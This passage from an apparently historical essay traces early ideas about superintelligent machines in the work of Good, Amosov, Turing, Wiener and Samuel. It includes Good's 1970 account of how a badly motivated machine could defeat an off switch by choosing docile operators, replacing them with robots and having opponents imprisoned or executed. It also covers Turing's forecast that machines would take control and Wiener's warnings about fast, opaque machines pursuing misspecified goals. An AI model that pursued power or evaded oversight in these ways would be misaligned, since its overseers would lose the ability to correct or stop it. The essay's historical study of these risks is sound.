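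with the preceding thoughts and the listener's frame of mind held constant. Suppose a listener is four times as likely to think of an umbrella after hearing that it is raining as after hearing that it is not. The value for the umbrella assembly is then log 4, and for the denial it is −log 4. Good compared the statement with its denial rather than with silence, because otherwise a statement that the listener already believed would have almost no meaning.

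Good thought the brain stores meanings to save space. If people can express every idea in a hundred ways, a brain that stored each wording separately would need 10,000 links between wordings for every link between two ideas. He expected that an ultraintelligent machine would also need to store meanings for this reason.

### Why Good expected artificial neural circuitry

A conventional computer of the time was poorly suited to this kind of memory. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains about 450 million pairs, and Good thought it was hardly practical to list all their associations for immediate use. Nerve signals are too slow for the brain to check its memories one by one, so he concluded that it searches many at once. He wanted a machine that did the same, with millions of units working in parallel and perhaps communicating by tiny radio transmitters. An ordinary computer would handle the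 more formal work. Good acknowledged that the parallel design might be unnecessary, since electronic components are more reliable than neurons.

A neural network also offered a way to avoid some unsolved problems. Good expected it to learn meanings through reward and punishment, much like a child, so its designers would not need a complete theory of language. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had already suggested that people might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it.

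The experimental support for this was thin. The 1959 paper came from a lecture Good gave at IBM in December 1958 about the perceptron, a neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Good reported that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems. The perceptron could apparently tell whether a shape was on the left or the right, and there was a rumour that it could tell squares from circles. Good still thought the approach was reasonable. According to Barrat, Good said in a 1996 interview that his work on neural networks had moved him to write the 1965 paper. Good had already described an "explosion" of this kind in the IBM lecture, before the 1962 talks to which Barrat traces the idea of the intelligence explosion.

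### Good's subassemblies and Amosov's levels

Amosov's levels of models have a lot in common with this theory. Both men explained long-term memory by connections between neurons that strengthen with use, and both described meaning as layers of activity, with sensory patterns at the bottom and abstractions higher up. To stop all the patterns from dominating at once, Amosov proposed his system of strengthening and inhibition, while Good relied on a control region deep in the brain that the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield had suggested. Both identified the dominant pattern with conscious thought and weaker activity with the unconscious.

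Amosov's and Good's layers work differently. In one of Amosov's diagrams, a single element represents a whole model. Good rejected "one concept, one neuron" and spread each concept across much of the cortex. He also considered strict layers only a first approximation, because recognition works in both directions. A brown patch is more likely to be a cow if it has four things that look like legs, and each of those is more likely to be a leg if the rest looks like a cow. In Amosov's eight-receptor example, signals travel only upwards.

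Good and Amosov also planned to give their machines knowledge in different ways. Amosov relied on specialists and their heuristic models, whereas Good wanted a human instructor to teach a machine that had sight, touch and artificial limbs. After the TAIR tests, Amosov's department decided that it needed trainable networks, which brought it closer to Good's position.

There is no evidence that either man drew on the other's work. Good finished revising his paper the year before Amosov's monograph appeared, and his list of more than a hundred references does not include Amosov. The similarities may instead come from the neurophysiology of the time.

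### Did Amosov's machines design their successors?

The main difference is that Good's machine designs a better machine. Amosov came nearest to this in the 1968 booklet, with his self-organising system of machines and his models that change their own programs as they learn. But a system can learn and grow without designing a better one.

In the abstract of *Modeling of intelligence*, Amosov came close to Good's idea in another way when he predicted that an artificial intelligence could "greatly accelerate the advance of science". Since the study of intelligence is itself a science, it follows easily that such machines could speed up the work on their own successors, but Amosov did not draw that conclusion in the abstract. The idea of machines designing better machines belongs to Good, unless it appears in Amosov's 1965 monograph or in *Artificial Reason*.

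Amosov's practical proposal was for an artificial intellect without creativity or will, which could hardly design a better machine by itself. Good avoided this problem by including every intellectual ability in his definition. But Amosov's comparison was more useful for Good's argument. He wrote of a model "smarter" than its creators taken together, and a machine would have to be smarter in that sense to outdo the team that built it.

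### Survival, extinction and the forecast

Good said little about why human survival depended on the machine. He thought it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve problems created by "microbes and men". Barrat thinks he meant dangers such as the nuclear arms race, which fits Good's later comment that he was writing during the Cold War. Amosov hoped that machines would improve medicine, upbringing and government, but did not claim that human survival depended on them.

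In the same paper, Good recognised that the machine might make the human race redundant. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, but warned that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value could be negative. He also asked whether such a machine could feel pain, and whether people should dismantle it once it was obsolete.

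Good had been blunter in the IBM lecture, where he expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. The result would be either utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the situation, so people had to give them "the aim of serving human beings". He thought the change would be abrupt because a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it neared a critical size. He therefore favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. John von Neumann had described a similar threshold for self-reproducing machines in 1949, as the blogger lukeprog notes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Machines above it can build more complex machines rather than only simpler ones.

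In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers and a scheme for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation. lukeprog quotes his hope that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. Good also explained why an off switch might not work. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest good pay for them and pick older men who did not fear for their jobs. It could then replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed and eventually have them imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people must watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians. This is better than relying on a docile machine's advice, because a badly motivated machine would use its advice to gain power.

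Good's forecasts became less precise over time. In 1958 he guessed that if a really useful artificial brain came within a century at all, it would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between about 1972 and 1989. In the 1965 paper, he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and in 1970 he expected one within a few decades. Amosov was vaguer still. He wrote of decades of experiments in the 1968 booklet and of the "nondistant future" in the later abstract.

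The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. In 1993 Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good was much more accurate about the design than about the date. He expected a very large artificial neural network that learned partly through reinforcement and was fluent in ordinary language, and the large language models of the 2020s fit that description well. His main argument concerns what would happen once such a machine existed, so the missed date does not refute it.

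Good eventually became more pessimistic about the outcome. When he received a Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he submitted a short third-person biography that nobody read aloud at the ceremony. His assistant Leslie Pendleton later gave a copy to Barrat. In it, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. He had named extermination as a possibility forty years earlier, but now he thought it was more likely.

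## Turing and Wiener on machines that outgrow their makers

Fourteen years before Good's paper appeared, his wartime colleague Alan Turing said in a talk that people should expect machines to take control. He imagined machines that learn as children do and end up cleverer than their teachers. Norbert Wiener gave a related warning in 1960, but he worried about machines that people might not understand until it was too late to stop them.

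### The imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, an opinion poll could settle it, which he considered absurd. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before.

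Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that, after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly. The computer then running at Manchester had a capacity of about 165,000 binary digits, so he was assuming roughly 6,000 times as much storage.

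Turing's imitation game tests whether a machine can pass for a person, so it can't show that a machine has surpassed people. One of his sample questions asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The sample reply, given after about thirty seconds, is 105,621, which is 100 too low. An instant, correct answer would reveal that the player was a machine. Turing admitted that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail for that reason, but he thought this needn't be a worry if some machine could pass.

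Turing also argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of definite states. The remaining task was to find the right program. Amosov similarly separated the program from its material, but he wanted networks of elements that resemble neurons. Turing was less concerned with copying the brain's design. He thought the use of electricity in both nerves and computers was a superficial similarity, and advised looking for mathematical analogies of function instead.

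### A schoolmaster with two keys

Turing proposed starting with a child-like machine and educating it, rather than writing a program for an adult mind. In the 1950 paper, he compared this with evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution because the experimenter could use intelligence.

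In his 1951 talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing described the schooling in more detail. A schoolmaster who did not know in detail how the machine worked would teach it through a typewriter. The mechanic who built it could repair it or return it to an earlier state, but was not allowed to teach it. This rule was meant to prevent cheating, because a builder could otherwise choose lessons that merely assembled a structure planned in advance. Turing thought that would be almost as bad as hiding a man in the machine.

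The machine would keep a dated, indexed record of everything people said to it and every move in its games. When it had to choose, it would look up similar situations, check what it had done and how that had turned out, and at first make the choice that most of those cases favored. Later it might study the record and find a better rule.

This method needs some idea of a good outcome, so Turing gave the schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine would come to treat anything that regularly accompanied pleasure as desirable. In time, the schoolmaster would need only a few angry words instead of the pain key.

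Turing also wanted some of the machine's choices to be random, partly because this would help with experiments. If an experimenter secretly fixed ten choices that each had two options, about one machine in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would make the same ten choices by chance. Turing concluded that at least that proportion of machines would develop as far as the one the experimenter had helped.

Pleasant and unpleasant feelings also drive behaviour in Amosov's theory, where they reflect the body's needs. Turing's machine has no body, so a person has to supply its first motives. Turing's pleasure and pain keys would supply something missing from Amosov's plan for an artificial intellect without emotions, since Turing found it "very difficult to see how to proceed" without something like pleasure.

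The keys are a weak form of control, however. As the machine learns, it acts more and more on wants it has picked up by association, and a schoolmaster who doesn't know its workings can't inspect them. Amosov had a similar worry when he wrote that self-learning changes a model's original programs. Neither man explained how to make sure the machine acquired the wants its teacher intended.

### Forecast or satire?

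Turing said in the 1951 talk that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, in the way described in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872).

Turing's reasons make it plausible that machines would get ahead of people, because machines wouldn't have to start again with each generation. But his reasons don't show that the machines would seek power, or that people would give it to them. In a BBC broadcast in May 1951, he said that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but that people would still feel "greatly humbled".

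In 2023 Gonçalves argued that such passages are satire aimed at intellectuals who wanted to protect their position, rather than at humanity. There is good evidence for this. In a 1947 lecture, Turing predicted that the "masters" who programmed computers might resist the automation of their work by surrounding it with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". The next year he wrote that intellectual people had more to lose than others from admitting that humans could have a rival in intellect. In the 1951 talk, he expected opposition from intellectuals who feared losing their jobs. Gonçalves concludes that Turing hoped machines educated by individuals, not by states or large companies, would spread power more evenly.

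This is convincing about Turing's tone and targets, but it is no reason to dismiss the forecast. Gonçalves agrees that Turing believed in the machines he described. In the BBC broadcast, Turing was discussing a danger to the human species rather than to professors. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. He could easily have enjoyed mocking his colleagues' vanity and still thought that machines would overtake them.

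The idea that Turing hoped to spread power is more doubtful. Gonçalves infers it largely from how Turing imagined people would raise the machines, and the talk ends with the machines in charge. The remark about machines taking control is probably the most playful part of the forecast, since Turing cited a novel for it and did not explain how it would happen.

### Wiener's argument of 1960

Wiener took Butler's warning seriously too. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Anokhin relied on a similar principle in Moscow two years later. People who held this belief often inferred that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener thought this was wrong even for machines no more intelligent than people.

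Wiener started with machines that learn to play games. A simple program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews earlier games, works out which weights best fit the wins, and continues with those. He reported that checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of this learning. The programmer had chosen the list of factors but not the final weights, and so no longer had an effective understanding of how the program reached its moves.

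The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls Samuel's checkers program a monumental achievement for its day but says it never lived up to its billing. Still, Wiener only needed a case in which a program's play had moved beyond its author's understanding, and a program that beats its author is a reasonable example even if it isn't a champion.

Wiener next considered speed. He allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but this is no help if the machine finishes first. He compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient has sound muscles but cannot stand because he can no longer sense his body's position. Similarly, an off switch is useless to people who don't yet know that something is wrong. This answers Turing's remark about turning off the power better than any claim that the machine would resist. It also fits Wiener's background, since he had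 developed cybernetics while working on an anti-aircraft gun, as Bynum recounts in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*.

Wiener's last point was that the purpose people put into a machine had better be the one they really desire, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". His most serious example was a machine that learns when to push the button in a nuclear war. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to teach it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to write the rules for victory. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

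The three points are much stronger together, because the danger comes when people choose the wrong purpose and can't see the mistake until the machine has acted. A badly chosen purpose does limited harm if people notice in time, and a fast machine that nobody understands is less worrying if its purpose is right.

None of this requires an intelligence explosion. Wiener saw no definite limit to how far learning machines could develop, but he expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time.

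Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. He wrote that owners want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. The comparison is the weakest part of the article, because a slave has interests that conflict with the owner's, and nothing Wiener wrote about learning, speed or purpose shows that a machine would have interests of its own.

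### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, published a reply in *Science* that September. In the extract on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules. To believe otherwise, he wrote, is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

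Samuel's reply counters the comparison with slaves, but it hardly affects the war-game example. The machine there has no will either, since it only carries out the instruction to win. Wiener had compared machines to the genies of folklore because genies take wishes literally, and Samuel describes the same danger when he says that a machine does only what people tell it.

His "subsidiary intentions" are a further problem for him, because they can follow from the programmer's rules without the programmer having thought of them. Wiener gave the example of an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum production. In carrying out the owner's intention, the factory could fill up with unsaleable bottles and bankrupt the owner, who would learn too late that production should have stopped six months earlier.

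Samuel's own work contains a harmless case of this. In *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he had to give his program a "sense of direction" because it had no way to find the fastest win. He added a preference for the shorter route when positions were otherwise equal. He had plenty of time to notice what he had left out of a checkers program, but people might not have that time in a war.

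Samuel treated the idea that people are mechanical as absurd, but he would have needed a separate argument against Amosov, who regarded life itself as a set of programs.

### Jobs and decisions

Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), predicted an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour. Farm workers had some protection because they worked across large areas and dealt with varied crops and weather, though large plantations were already relying more on cotton-picking machines. He compared the economic effect of automatic machines to that of slave labour, and expected worse unemployment than in the 1930s.

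Turing was more interested in intellectual jobs. He thought intellectuals were probably wrong to fear unemployment, because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. He didn't say who would pay them for it, so this isn't very reassuring. Amosov's artificial intellect would also take over some intellectual work, but mainly reading scientific literature.

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener discussed people who hand decisions to machines. He thought some did so to escape responsibility, because a device they could not fully understand seemed objective. The future, he wrote, would not be "a comfortable hammock" where robot slaves wait on us (quoted in The Marginalian, 2019). He wrote that machines might help, but using them would require great honesty and intelligence.

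### Wiener's warning and Amosov's modelled society

Amosov's plan to choose a social system by modelling resembles Wiener's war game, with Amosov's criteria for a good society in place of the rules for victory. If those criteria differ from what citizens really want, a more powerful model may only find better ways to satisfy the wrong criteria. Amosov wanted psychologists to measure happiness precisely, but precision doesn't help if they measure the wrong thing.

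Amosov's answer would be feedback from the real society. Wiener also believed strongly in feedback, but he was more careful about when it fails. A surgeon who cools a patient can see the effect and adjust, but the effects of a new school system may take a generation to appear, and by then the country may have rebuilt much else on the same model. Wiener recognised this difficulty. He wrote that problems also arise when people take part in a process much slower than themselves, such as politics or science, because each person sees only a small part of it.

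Human rulers face the same delay, and Amosov thought they used cruder models than computers would, so Wiener's argument doesn't show that rulers would govern better without computers. If officials treat the computer's model as advice and keep asking whether its criteria are right, the two men's views are similar. They differ much more over Amosov's expectation that working models could control things without a human.

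### Wiener in Moscow and the Russian translations

About seven weeks after his article appeared in *Science*, Wiener was in Moscow for the first congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control. More than 1,200 scientists from 30 countries attended. *From the History of Russian Computer Science* (Fet, 2012) records that Wiener took part in the opening on 27 June 1960 and lectured the next day at the Polytechnic Museum on brain waves and self-organising systems. The hall was so full that people sat on the stairs, and he repeated the lecture on 1 July.

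*Literaturnaya gazeta* published an interview with Wiener on 30 June, ten years after mocking him. He told the paper that reading Kolmogorov sometimes felt like reading his own thoughts. On 5 July he met Soviet philosophers at the offices of *Voprosy filosofii*, which printed a record of the discussion. The magazine *Priroda* (Nature) also published a conversation with him about cybernetics and humans.

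Other Western visitors had a harder time. In *Soviet Cybernetics and Computer Sciences, 1960*, the American computer scientist Feigenbaum reported that it was almost impossible to contact Soviet delegates outside the sessions. One Moscow institute turned away foreigners who had written invitations from its own director. Feigenbaum also heard a Soviet deputy premier tell the congress that automation would bring unemployment to "certain societies" that were not well equipped for it, a claim that Wiener's forecast about factory jobs would have supported.

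The congress continued in Kyiv and Leningrad from 3 July, but Wiener was in Moscow on 5 July, and Fet's account of the visit mentions no meeting with Amosov.

Amosov could have read Wiener in Russian, because translations had been appearing since 1958, after the official line on cybernetics changed. A Georgian translation of *The Human Use of Human Beings* came out in Tbilisi in 1961. Turing's 1950 paper was known in Moscow by 1961, when Kolmogorov discussed it in his lecture. Turing's 1951 talk was much harder to find, and was still not readily available when the journal *Philosophia Mathematica* reprinted it in 1996. Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* appeared only a year before Amosov's monograph. Amosov could have read some of Wiener's work and perhaps Turing's 1950 paper, but that does not establish that either man influenced his argument for artificial reason.
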